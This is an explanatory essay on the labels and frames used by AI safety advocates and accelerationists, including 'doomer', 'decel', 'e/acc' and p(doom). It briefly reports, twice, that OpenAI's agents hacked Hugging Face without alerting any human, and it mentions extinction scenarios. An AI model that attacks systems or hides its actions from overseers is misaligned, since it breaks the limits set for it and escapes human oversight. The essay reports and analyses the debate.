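# "Doomers" and "Accelerationists": How Each Side of the AI Debate Named and Framed the Other

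## The two camps, and how labels and frames work

Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, people have argued in public about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is and how fast companies should build it. Opponents call those who warn of catastrophe "doomers" or "decels" (short for "decelerationists"), and call those who want faster progress "reckless". These words are labels. A label is a short name for a group, often chosen by its opponents, that carries a judgment about the people in it. It usually belongs to a frame, a longer account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done.

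Two other terms are more neutral. "Safety advocates" argue that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks and needs restraint. "Accelerationists" argue that developers should build AI faster and with little regulation. Even "accelerationist" is open to dispute, since some people call themselves that and others reject the label.

### The camps, and the people outside them

Accelerationists expect AI to speed up medicine, raise productivity and living standards, and take over dangerous or unpleasant work. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this case in a widely read 2023 blog post, "Why AI Will Save the World", arguing that earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they eliminated and that fears of extinction were overblown. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has more recently become a leading opponent of calls for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio's *The AI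 safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, separates effective accelerationists (e/acc), whose movement named itself on Twitter in 2022, from a "tech right" that includes Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks. The tech right also argues, on nationalist grounds, that regulation could let China overtake the United States. Outsiders easily confuse the two groups because they want much the same policy.

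Safety advocates fear that AI systems will surpass human intelligence, act on their own and kill much or all of humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on deep learning helped start the modern field, has repeatedly warned of this in recent years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is another well-known member of this camp.

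Many participants fit neither description. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, belongs to a group that wants to focus on harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring systems and surveillance. Some in that group regard talk of extinction as a distraction. People who see AI as a "normal technology" reject both the utopian and the dystopian story. Steve Bannon, once a strategist for Donald Trump, wants to slow AI down and talks about jobs, child safety and the political power of technology companies.

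Dario Amodei is the hardest person to place in either camp. He runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, but has called for a slowdown. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted his warning that AI could wipe out humanity with Huang's view that this is nonsense, which put Amodei on the doomers' side of the headline. A week earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it of racing towards superintelligence. Amodei can therefore look like a doomer or an accelerationist, depending on whether the observer sides with Huang or Coxon.

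Effective altruism (EA), a name that turns up on all sides of the dispute, is a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to choose causes. Its members first concentrated on global poverty. Many later turned to disasters that could threaten humanity's future, such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI, and EA donors have funded much AI safety work. Effective altruists have more varied roles than Texas Public Radio's guide suggests. It says they generally pay for safety work, while other safety advocates do that work and campaign for regulation, but its own list of prominent effective altruists includes Yudkowsky, whose institute does research, and Amodei, whose company sells AI. A person can also fear AI without any tie to EA, or give to EA charities against poverty and never think about AI. Critics often ignore these differences and use "AI doomers" as a derisive name for effective altruists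 in general. Some also use the movement's own name as a reproach. In September 2026, for example, the US Defense Department posted that it stood for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The notation comes from mathematics, where p(X) is the probability of X. The number is less exact than it looks, because speakers often leave out what counts as doom, by what date, and whether the figure assumes that someone builds superintelligent AI at all. Suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance that someone builds such a system this century, a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, and no chance of it otherwise. Her p(doom) is 20% if the figure assumes the system is built, and 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, if it doesn't. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore quote different numbers. People who quote the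 same number can also disagree about what to do. At 10%, one person may want a worldwide ban, while another may think the benefits are worth the gamble.

### A short timeline

- **2022:** A group of Twitter users launched e/acc, in a play on the name of effective altruism. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
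- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Amodei signed it.
- **June 2023:** Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World".
- **November 2023:** A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of EA, of fraud and conspiracy. In the same month OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week.
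- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models.
- **April 2025:** Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei and other chief executives called for a slowdown.
- **November 2026:** Americans are due to vote in midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman founded, supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against advocates of regulation.

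### What a frame does

The word "frame" goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1974 used it for the mental schemes by which people recognise and label what is going on around them. Ryan and Gamson (2015), in *Are Frames Enough?*, put it more simply, saying that a frame organises thought so that some facts look important and others are easy to overlook. In the summer of 2026, for example, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. A safety advocate and an accelerationist can agree on every detail of what the agents did, yet the first can treat it as proof that developers cannot control their systems and the second as a security flaw of the sort that engineers find and fix.

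In a movement, people build frames together and for a purpose. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a review of the research up to that point, divided the work into three tasks. Diagnosis identifies a problem and assigns blame for it. The second task, which they called prognostic framing, is to propose a remedy and a plan for reaching it. Motivational framing is the call to action, the reasons why a listener should join in and not merely agree. Applied to AI, in simplified form, the tasks look like this:

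| Task | Safety advocates | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Companies are racing to build systems that nobody can control | Exaggerated fear and regulation hold back a beneficial technology |
| Remedy | Slow or pause development; regulate it | Build faster; keep regulation light |
| Call to action | The danger is grave and time is short | The benefits are huge and rivals will not wait |

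How people diagnose a problem tends to limit the remedies they find reasonable, though Benford and Snow said that only some research supported this. The AI debate shows that the limit can be loose. Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same Washington conference in September 2026 to demand restrictions on AI and more corporate accountability. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and China cut off completely from American AI.

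A movement can also divide over what to blame. Benford found that American peace groups of the 1980s fought bitterly over the main cause of the nuclear threat. Some blamed runaway technology, while others blamed the defence industry, capitalism, moral decline or one of the superpowers. AI safety advocates can similarly blame particular companies, the race between companies, the race with China or the technology itself, and each choice gives them different opponents.

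Benford's work on the same movement also bears on the word "doomer". He sorted the activists' reasons for action into severity (how bad the threat is), urgency, efficacy (whether action can help) and propriety (whether one has a duty to act). The more the activists stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed they could achieve anything, and they compensated by talking more about duty. If the same holds for AI, a safety advocate who describes the danger in the starkest terms may discourage the people he wants to recruit, and an opponent who calls him a doomer exploits a weakness that his own message created. The evidence comes from one movement against one weapon, so it gives a reason to look for the effect among safety advocates but doesn't prove that it exists there.

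### How opponents answer each other's frames

Counterframing means trying to discredit or replace an opponent's frame. A group reframes when it changes how it states its own claims, whether or not its beliefs change. Benford and Snow described reframing as a frequent result of counterframing, with a movement restating its case to limit the damage from an opponent's attack. An attack can put activists on the defensive for a while, but it can also force them to explain their proposals more clearly than they otherwise would have.

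Movements sometimes change how they present their case before opponents attack it. Chinese students in the 1989 democracy protests correctly expected the government to call them "counterrevolutionary" and to describe the protests as "turmoil". They presented themselves as reformers and chose tactics that matched traditional Chinese stories of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community. An observer who looked only for changes after an insult would miss this. Similarly, an AI safety advocate who stresses that she likes technology may be answering an attack, expecting one, or simply saying what she thinks.

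Opposing movements develop in response to each other, and recent research gives mixed support to the idea that they mirror each other. Rao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion*, found that American liberals and conservatives largely mirrored each other's increases in hostility online, especially around key events. The events may have angered both sides at once, so this does not show that each side was responding to the other. Their frames stayed distinct, however, and each side grew more hostile when it discussed topics the other side favoured. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) compared 26 gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups in the United States and found significant asymmetries in organisation, where theorists had supposed a rough balance. Safety advocates and accelerationists therefore may not insult each other equally often or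 with equal effect.

In a 2000 study of the abortion debate, the sociologists Dawn McCaffrey and Jennifer Keys named three moves in such contests. The AI examples below are invented.

Polarization-vilification means dividing people into good and bad and placing the opponent among the bad. A safety advocate might say, "The men who run these companies would stake your children's lives on a higher share price." Frame debunking means attacking the opponent's account of the world. An accelerationist might say, "Every story about machines taking over rests on a thought experiment, and people told the same stories about electricity." Frame saving means repairing one's own account after an attack. The safety advocate might answer, "We have never opposed AI that cures disease; we oppose systems that their own makers cannot control."

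Either camp can make any of these moves. Frame saving most resembles reframing and is the hardest to establish from evidence. The sentence about curing disease might describe what the speaker always thought, or she might be quietly backing away from an earlier view. We can tell which only by checking her earlier statements.

None of this theory predicts which side will win. Benford and Snow complained that the many studies of framing contests explained little about their outcomes, beyond the circular point that the winners used the frames that resonated most. Activists also have little control over which stories journalists choose or how journalists present them. A label can therefore become common for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

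### What a speaker attacks with a label

A label lets a speaker vilify someone in a word or two without making an argument, so the target often struggles to find the right reply. The right reply depends on whether the speaker is attacking the target's beliefs, conduct or motives.

Calling someone a "doomer" attacks their belief and often their temperament, by implying that a gloomy character produced the forecast. Better evidence about AI is only a partial answer, because the target's ability to judge evidence is also in doubt. *Dangerous Machinery*, a study of the label "conspiracy theorist", describes the same double effect, in which the label opens both a person's claims and their competence to attack. "Doomer" is milder, and some people accept it without much concern, but the parallel suggests why safety advocates might respond by pointing to Hinton's scientific record or by saying exactly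 what evidence would change their minds. Those replies restore the credibility they need before people will listen to their evidence.

"Reckless" attacks conduct, by saying that someone took a risk a careful person would have refused. A company accused of it would naturally reply with a record of what it did: which tests it ran, which safeguards it had in place, and how it responded after an accident. Outsiders can check at least some of that record. The company can also change its behaviour, whereas no one can change their temperament. But the charge depends on a prior belief that the danger is real. An accelerationist who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will see nothing reckless in ignoring it. He will dispute the danger rather than discuss the safety record, and the argument will return to the original disagreement about the risk.

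"Regulatory capture" means bending regulation to serve the firms it should restrain. When critics accuse an AI company of this for requesting rules, they mean that its warnings of danger conceal a plan to burden its competitors. Evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't answer this charge, because the charge is about motive and a company can profit from a true warning. A better reply shows how the proposed rule would burden the company itself, or points to supporters of the rule who have nothing to gain from it. The speaker can also decline to discuss motives and defend the rule on its merits. Safety advocates make a similar charge when they say that Huang opposes a slowdown because he sells the chips. He does sell them, but his arguments against a slowdown need an answer either way.

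## The words "doomer" and "decel"

"Doomer" is older than the debate about AI. In the mid-2000s people used it on internet forums about peak oil, the theory that world oil production would soon reach a maximum and then fall, perhaps causing industrial society to collapse. The word had appeared in newspapers by 2008, but a blogger at Peak Oil Debunked had already written about no longer being a doomer in *307. CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006). A website had persuaded the blogger that modern farming depended entirely on fossil fuels, so billions of people would die of hunger or war as the oil ran short. The blogger fell into "a black despair", and then discovered at least two types of doomer. Fatalists saw no point in doing anything, while "powerdowners" wanted society to prepare by using less energy.

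Some peak-oil believers accepted the name "doomer". Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, ran a website that advised readers to eat lower on the food chain and consider not having children. Others disliked the name. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) quoted a Toronto Star article that counted the writer James Howard Kunstler among the "high priests of the doomer set", but Kunstler told The New Yorker that he had "never been a complete collapsitarian". A participant in the online discussion *Collapsitarians Unite and Fall Down Together* (2010) quoted an article that said believers called themselves doomers, and objected that this was a "deeply unfair, smarmy characterization".

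In September 2018, anonymous users of the message board 4chan drew a "Doomer" version of Wojak, a simple cartoon man whom people redraw to mock different types of person. Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018) traces the drawing to a post of 16 September on the site's /biz/ board, though other accounts place it on /r9k/. The character was 23, badly depressed and without hope, a counterpart to an earlier cartoon called the "30 Year-Old Boomer". A doomer could now simply be a gloomy young man, with no theory about oil or anything else, and the word has suggested gloom ever since.

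Climate politics brought "doomer" to a wider public. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in an essay, "What If We Stopped Pretending?", that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe, and commentators used the word in the row that followed. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked a similar paper by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, saying that its "doomist framing" would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change. Mann wanted more action and objected to people who had given up, whereas critics of AI doomers usually complain that doomers want governments to do far too much.

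### How "doomer" reached AI

Safety advocates made it easy for others to call them "doomers" because they talked about "doom" themselves. The expression "p(doom)" probably goes back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the discussion forum where Yudkowsky and others worked out many of the arguments about AI risk.

It is unclear who first applied the word "doomer" to people worried about AI. An early example from a critic is Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in spring 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause and an article by Yudkowsky in TIME. Techdirt, a technology blog, complained that respected newspapers had joined the tabloids in "populist scaremongering", and filed the piece under "don't be a doomer". The headline used "AI doomers" without explanation, so the phrase had probably been around for a while.

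People inside the safety world also used "doomer". In 2023 a LessWrong commenter reported that the word was common at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and at Constellation, a workspace for safety researchers in Berkeley, often with no insult intended. Another commenter used it for a set of beliefs typical of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). TechTarget, a trade publication, described "AI doomerism" as mostly a dismissive term and only sometimes a self-description, and one of its interviewees had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. Both accounts can be true, because a researcher who puts the risk at 10% may call a colleague at 90% a doomer without applying the word to herself.

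Critics spread "doomer" as an insult, but some insiders found it a convenient shorthand. Journalists have since used it as an ordinary description. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, applied it to people whose warnings were becoming "harder to dismiss".

### The case against saying it

In 2023 a LessWrong member asked others to avoid the word "doomer", in a post that also appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. The chief worry was that the word turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "given the evidence I've seen, I think catastrophe is likely" can change her mind when the evidence changes, which is harder for someone who has taken a side as a doomer. People's beliefs also tend to resemble those of the people around them, so pessimists and optimists about AI already form clusters. Naming a cluster makes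 it easier to treat as a tribe. The author had begun to hear "foomer" as well.

"Doomer" also sounds like "boomer", and by 2023 many people knew "OK boomer" as a way for young people to dismiss older ones. Opponents used "doomer" more often than the people it described did, and the author thought it hostile to give people a name that most of them hadn't chosen. The author had assumed a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but a few people at a party gave several different definitions. The sample was small, but it was enough to show that the word has no agreed meaning.

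The post proposed describing people by their specific belief, as in "people who assign 80+% to Doom", or using "AI pessimist" and "AI concerned" when a short name was needed. Commenters found this hard to put into practice. One pointed out that Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are pessimistic about AI in many ways but harshly criticize the idea that it will kill everyone, so "AI pessimist" would group them with the people they criticize.

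Another commenter argued that safety advocates had left their critics no polite name to use. The advocates used to call themselves the "AI safety community", but Yudkowsky had come to think that the phrase now covered work on quite different problems, and had campaigned to replace it with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone adopted. Critics were therefore told that "AI safety" was inaccurate and that "doomers" was rude. The commenter reasoned that others needed some name for people who were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, and so used "doomers" despite the objection.

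That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a one-word substitute. It is less convincing as a defence of "doomer" in an argument about evidence, where a critic nearly always has room for a longer phrase. The post even argued that longer phrases have an advantage, because they discourage people from talking about groups instead of ideas. The identity argument is weak in another way, because it applies to almost any short name, including "AI pessimist". One commenter blamed the way Twitter rewards people for performing to their followers, and expected a change of vocabulary to make almost no difference.

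The commenters also considered whether safety advocates had started the name-calling. One suggested that critics would answer a complaint about "doomer" by saying, "you started it by calling us AI Risk Deniers". Asked for an example, the commenter remembered a meme that had angered a particular critic but couldn't find it. Calling a sceptic a "denier" is roughly like calling a worried person a "doomer", since both words make the person's judgment the issue.

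The ambiguity has consequences, because people who fit one meaning of "doomer" may be nowhere near another. Safety advocates have distinguished three:

| What a "doomer" believes | Who fits |
|---|---|
| AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it | Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, such as Hinton and Amodei |
| Extinction is highly probable, but people should still try to prevent it | Yudkowsky and others at MIRI |
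| Extinction is inevitable, and trying to prevent it is pointless | Few people in the AI debate; a common meaning in climate politics |

Amodei is a doomer by the first definition but not the second. A critic who ignores the difference can refute the claim that extinction is certain and leave readers thinking he has refuted Amodei. Fatalism about AI is rare, and many people who fear AI are enthusiastic about almost every other technology.

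Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, tried to fix the problem with labels based on p(doom). A "fractionalist" puts it below 2%, the "wary" between about 2% and 20%, the "alarmed" between 20% and 80%, and the "grim" above that. These terms are clearer, as long as everyone means the same thing by p(doom), but they haven't caught on. Bensinger also suggested separate names for people's views on whether and when anyone should build human-level AI.

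### What "decel" adds

"Decel" labels people by what they want done. Supporters of e/acc shortened it from "decelerationist" and used it on Twitter, alongside "doomer", for their opponents. By October 2023, a writer for 404 Media, a technology news site, expected readers to respond with "decel" despite claiming to be "a big fan" of technology in general.

Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024), posted on the dictionary's blog on 29 July, defined a decel as someone who believes that AI and other technologies are developing so quickly that they will probably cause very serious problems, and who wants to slow progress deliberately. Its example came from a TechCrunch article published three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. TechCrunch counted Elon Musk and other signatories of the pause letter among the decels, but added that they were "still in favor of building new AI tech" and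 wanted more care taken.

Cambridge's definition of "decel" includes a belief about danger, but people often apply the word without regard to whether someone thinks AI will kill everyone. Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel* used it for Texas Republicans who wanted to spend public money on fossil-fuel plants to protect them from cheap solar power. It also applied the word to the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s, calling them perhaps the most successful decels in recent history. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later applied it to Donald Trump.

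This makes "decel" useful to an accelerationist who wants a single opponent. Yudkowsky, a trade unionist worried about layoffs and a parent who wants chatbots kept away from children can all be decels, even if they agree on little else. "Doomer" would fit only Yudkowsky. A person can also be a doomer without being a decel, if she thinks catastrophe is likely but expects a pause to hand the lead to less careful developers. "Decel" also misdescribes the policy views of some people it is applied to. Someone who wants independent tests before a company releases a model may have no objection to faster research.

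Many readers also hear in "decel" an echo of "incel", the name for men who blame women for their involuntary celibacy. The echo could be an accident, because "decel" is short for "deceleration". But in *E/acc rising*, an essay written just after Forbes revealed who was behind the best-known e/acc account, Santiago Cortés listed "safetycels" beside decels and doomers as names for people who put safety first. "Safety" has no "cel" in it, so whoever coined "safetycel" must have added the ending as an insult. So by late 2023, some people in these circles had noticed the echo and were playing with it. It is still unknown whether the first person to write "decel" intended it, and Cambridge's entry doesn't mention incels.

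### Andreessen's case against delay

Marc Andreessen argued in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on his firm's website on 16 October 2023, that slowing AI kills people, which would make "decel" a grave accusation if true. He wrote that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

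Andreessen also listed his enemies. One was "the ivory tower", whose experts he accused of "playing God with everyone else's lives" (Fortune, 2023). VentureBeat reported that the list included trust and safety, the work of protecting users from abuse on online platforms, and ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards by which some investors judge companies. Grosser's artwork *Techno Optimist Manifesto* hides most of Andreessen's text, but one of the lines it leaves readable is "Our enemy is deceleration, de-growth, depopulation".

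Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have made a powerful case if he had stopped before his list of enemies. He described the enemies as bad ideas, not people, but only people can commit murder, and critics took that charge personally. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which was hostile to both camps, said he equated anyone who wants guardrails with murderers. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Andreessen cited 56 allies and nobody who disagreed with him, and treated dissenters as immoral.

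The argument about lives deserves attention apart from the insults. It needs four premises:

1. AI will prevent many deaths that people couldn't otherwise prevent.
2. Slowing AI would postpone those benefits.
3. Faster development won't cause deaths on a similar or larger scale.
4. Blocking a technology that would have saved someone is morally like killing them.

Many safety advocates grant the first premise. They can reply that the second depends on what is slowed. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter applied to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Doctors could still have used existing models, and researchers could still have built specialised medical tools. An accelerationist might answer that the most powerful general systems will find the best cures. If so, some people would die because of a pause, and safety advocates should admit it.

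They disagree most with the third premise, which Andreessen needs and which a sceptic about extinction will hardly notice. A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The delay would still save more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300, even if one ignores future generations. If AI would prevent every death, the threshold rises to 0.75 points.

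The figures are invented, but they raise a better question, which is how much safer a year's delay would make us. Someone who thinks researchers would use the year to learn how to control AI will put the benefit well above the threshold. Someone who expects Chinese laboratories to keep working may think the delay would make us no safer, or even less safe. If so, Andreessen is right that delay leads to more deaths. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of the roughly 108 statements in Andreessen's manifesto, but objected to accelerationism where AI might threaten humanity's existence.

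Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to rescue them, and the law usually does too. Anyone who drops that distinction to call a regulator's delay of a cure murder must drop it for both sides. A company that releases a system which kills people could then hardly excuse itself by saying it meant well.

### "Doomer" as a name for a failed forecaster

By 2025 some accelerationists were using "doomer" for people they said events had already proved wrong. In August of that year David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, announced on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* set out his reasons. Five American companies were competing hard at the frontier, and none had taken all the power. Open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Sacks expected many specialised agents rather than a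 single superintelligence that captured all the value. Models were still "at zero" in setting their own objectives, he wrote, and people had to prompt them heavily and check their work.

Some safety advocates predicted that a single company's AI would improve itself so fast that it left every rival behind. Most of Sacks's points, including the five close competitors, count against that prediction. But other advocates worry because several companies are racing one another, which is the situation Sacks described. He was also judging long-range forecasts by a single summer, and he conceded that the situation "could change". Part of it did a year later, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without alerting any human, which is hard to reconcile with his description of models that depend on people at every step.

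"Doomer" also came to be used for the public's general pessimism about AI. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks warned that a "fit of pessimism" could make America lose the AI race. He cited a Stanford finding that 83% of respondents in China saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, against 39% in the United States. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, called the attitude Sacks was attacking the "AI doomer mindset" and defined it as the view that unconstrained AI will do humanity more harm than good. A person could hold that view because of lost jobs or faked videos, without thinking about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sacks himself has blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

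HumanProgress, a pro-growth website, made the charge of failed prophecy by comparing Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted huge famines, which never came even though the population more than doubled to over eight billion. HumanProgress called both men fatalists. The comparison is a reasonable warning against trusting confident predictions of disaster, but Ehrlich's failure is evidence about his model of food and population. It is little evidence of whether anyone can control a machine cleverer than its makers. Yudkowsky is also not a fatalist in the ordinary sense, since he thinks people should try to prevent the disaster he expects.

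Safety advocates also have a more general answer, based on calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if things to which she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. In 2026 the safety-minded writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned in his newsletter, thezvi, that if 2027 passed without catastrophe or upheaval, some people would declare everyone who had thought it possible permanently discredited. He accepted that those forecasters should lose some credibility, but compared them with Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance of winning in 2016 when others were 99% sure of Hillary Clinton. If Clinton had won, Silver would have looked a little worse than his rivals, but his forecast wouldn't have made him a fool.

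Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI transforms the world by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives 1%. If nothing happens, the sceptic had put 99% on the correct outcome and the forecaster 80%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by about 1.2 to 1. If the transformation comes, the evidence favours the forecaster by 20 to 1. One quiet year should therefore shift our trust only slightly towards the sceptic, but several in a row should shift it a good deal more, at least if the forecaster keeps giving 20% to the next year.

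Mowshowitz added that when people keep updating a forecast, the event will usually happen later than the earliest median date they ever gave, meaning the date by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened. That is true, but a forecaster who moves the date back every year can use this defence indefinitely. It works best for people who published probabilities with dates, and it doesn't help anyone who said disaster was certain. Much of what doomers have said falls between the two. HumanProgress quoted Yudkowsky as giving children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". Those children will start kindergarten in about 2028, so it is too early to call the remark a failure, and even then nobody will be able to score it properly, because "a fair chance" isn't a number.

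## The words "e/acc", "reckless" and "cult"

The supporters of e/acc named themselves, at first half joking, whereas safety advocates got the names "doomer" and "decel" mostly from their opponents. Know Your Meme's *What Is 'Effective Accelerationism,' The AI-Inspired Ideology?* traces the term to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when three Twitter users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". One of them went by Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement, reports that he later admitted his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost".

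The name "e/acc" mocked effective altruism (EA). It kept the boastful "effective" and replaced altruism with acceleration, so anyone who knew EA could see who the opponent was. The names were similar enough to cause confusion, and the founders had to explain in their first document that e/acc and EA were different.

Many of the first readers were confused or rude. Several asked crudely what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja said accelerationism had become "just a buzzword", and Timnit Gebru called the founders "absolutely bonkers" and complained of their "fanaticism + god complex". Others parodied the name. A comment on Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quoted a plan for "Effective Effectivism", a movement to create ideologies with "effective" in the title that really were effective.

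### The older word "accelerationism"

The founders chose the name "e/acc", but the word they shortened, "accelerationism", began as an insult. The theorist Benjamin Noys coined it to criticise the British philosopher Nick Land and his followers, who welcomed the way capitalism and technology break up old social structures. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the word for a left-wing programme in their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", and Land later accepted it too. This history comes from 421's *A Guide to Understanding Accelerationism, the Ideology of the Apocalypse*. Know Your Meme says Land coined the word, but 421's account is more convincing because it names the book in which Noys developed the term.

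Left and right accelerationists then shortened their names to l/acc and r/acc, which is where the slash in "e/acc" comes from. Some earlier accelerationists reject any association with e/acc. In the philosophical tradition, capitalism imposes acceleration on people whether they like it or not, so urging anyone to accelerate makes little sense. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismissed e/acc as "rubbish" and as market optimism under a new name.

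### The argument from physics

In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, tried to give the joke a foundation in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They began with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which is that matter with a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight, may rearrange itself in ways that capture and use more of that energy. They held that life emerged like this, and extended the idea to intelligence, markets and whole civilisations, all of which they saw as better and better ways to capture energy. They argued that AI would continue the process, so people should speed it up.

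Some of the language e/acc's followers used was openly religious. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics, quotes them as having "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and wanting to follow the "will of the universe". They expected the process to end in a "technocapital singularity".

The physics behind e/acc's argument is real, but it supports much less than its proponents need. When a system exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T, a particular change is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reversal, where Q is the heat released and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, that ratio is about 22,000. Changes that release a lot of heat, such as a log burning, are therefore hard to undo. But the equation doesn't imply that matter will become intelligent, or that an intelligent species will beat a stupid one, since processes that involve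 no intelligence, such as forest fires, also release a lot of heat.

The larger gap is between what the universe does and what people ought to do. Even if physics favoured growth, we could still ask whether a particular kind of growth was good. The hosts of the podcast Bankless, who interviewed Jezos, titled one chapter of the episode "Cancer Also Grows?" An accelerationist can avoid the objection by dropping the physics and making the better argument, as Andreessen does, that growth has made people healthier and richer.

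Jezos and bayeslord also told readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but have no experiences, because conscious minds would outcompete them. If this prediction were wrong, even the most successful e/acc future might contain no conscious minds. A reader commented under the notes that fitting neatly into a philosophy doesn't make something true, and compared the programme to taping humanity's foot to the accelerator and putting on a blindfold.

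### What opponents made of the name

Unlike the people others call doomers, e/acc's supporters chose their own name and had a founding document, which critics used to argue that the movement didn't care whether humans survived. Business Insider claimed in a December 2023 headline, reproduced by Language Log, that e/acc "doesn't care if humans are replaced by AI" as long as its supporters make money. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI the month before, said that EA and e/acc were "mostly the same people" and differed only on whether the end of humanity would be a problem.

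The founders objected, and Bayeslord said he never again wanted to see a tweet claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. He called such work "valuable", but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". This answers the claim that e/acc opposes all safety research. It doesn't fully answer the charge of indifference, because the notes also declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not be made of flesh. Someone who believes that can still be horrified by the killing of every human, but they lack one reason for caution that most people share, because they don't object in principle to machines eventually replacing us.

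Effective altruists disagreed about whether to reply to e/acc. Some thought its arguments were so poor, and its following so small, that it was best to ignore it. Others pointed out that Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, had already added "e/acc" to his profile, and argued that if nobody replied, undecided people would hear only one side.

Critics also accused e/acc of giving investors a cover for making money. Citation Needed made this charge against both movements, arguing that they lent a "thin philosophical veneer" to impulses the industry had always had. The charge became easier to make in December 2023, when Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. Verdon posted a photo under his real name the next day. He ran Extropic, a company that develops computing hardware for AI, so he stood to gain if people built more AI. Readers of his anonymous account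 couldn't have known that. His argument from physics was weak regardless of his financial interest.

After Forbes named him, Verdon presented e/acc as a defence. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed him, described it as a "cultural counterforce" to "degrowth and doomer movements" that spread distrust of technology. Critics thought it sounded more like a threat. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (Pam, 2025), a repost of a Techdirt article, said that e/acc offers humanity only two options, "accelerate or die". Verdon had said something similar as Jezos: "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death".

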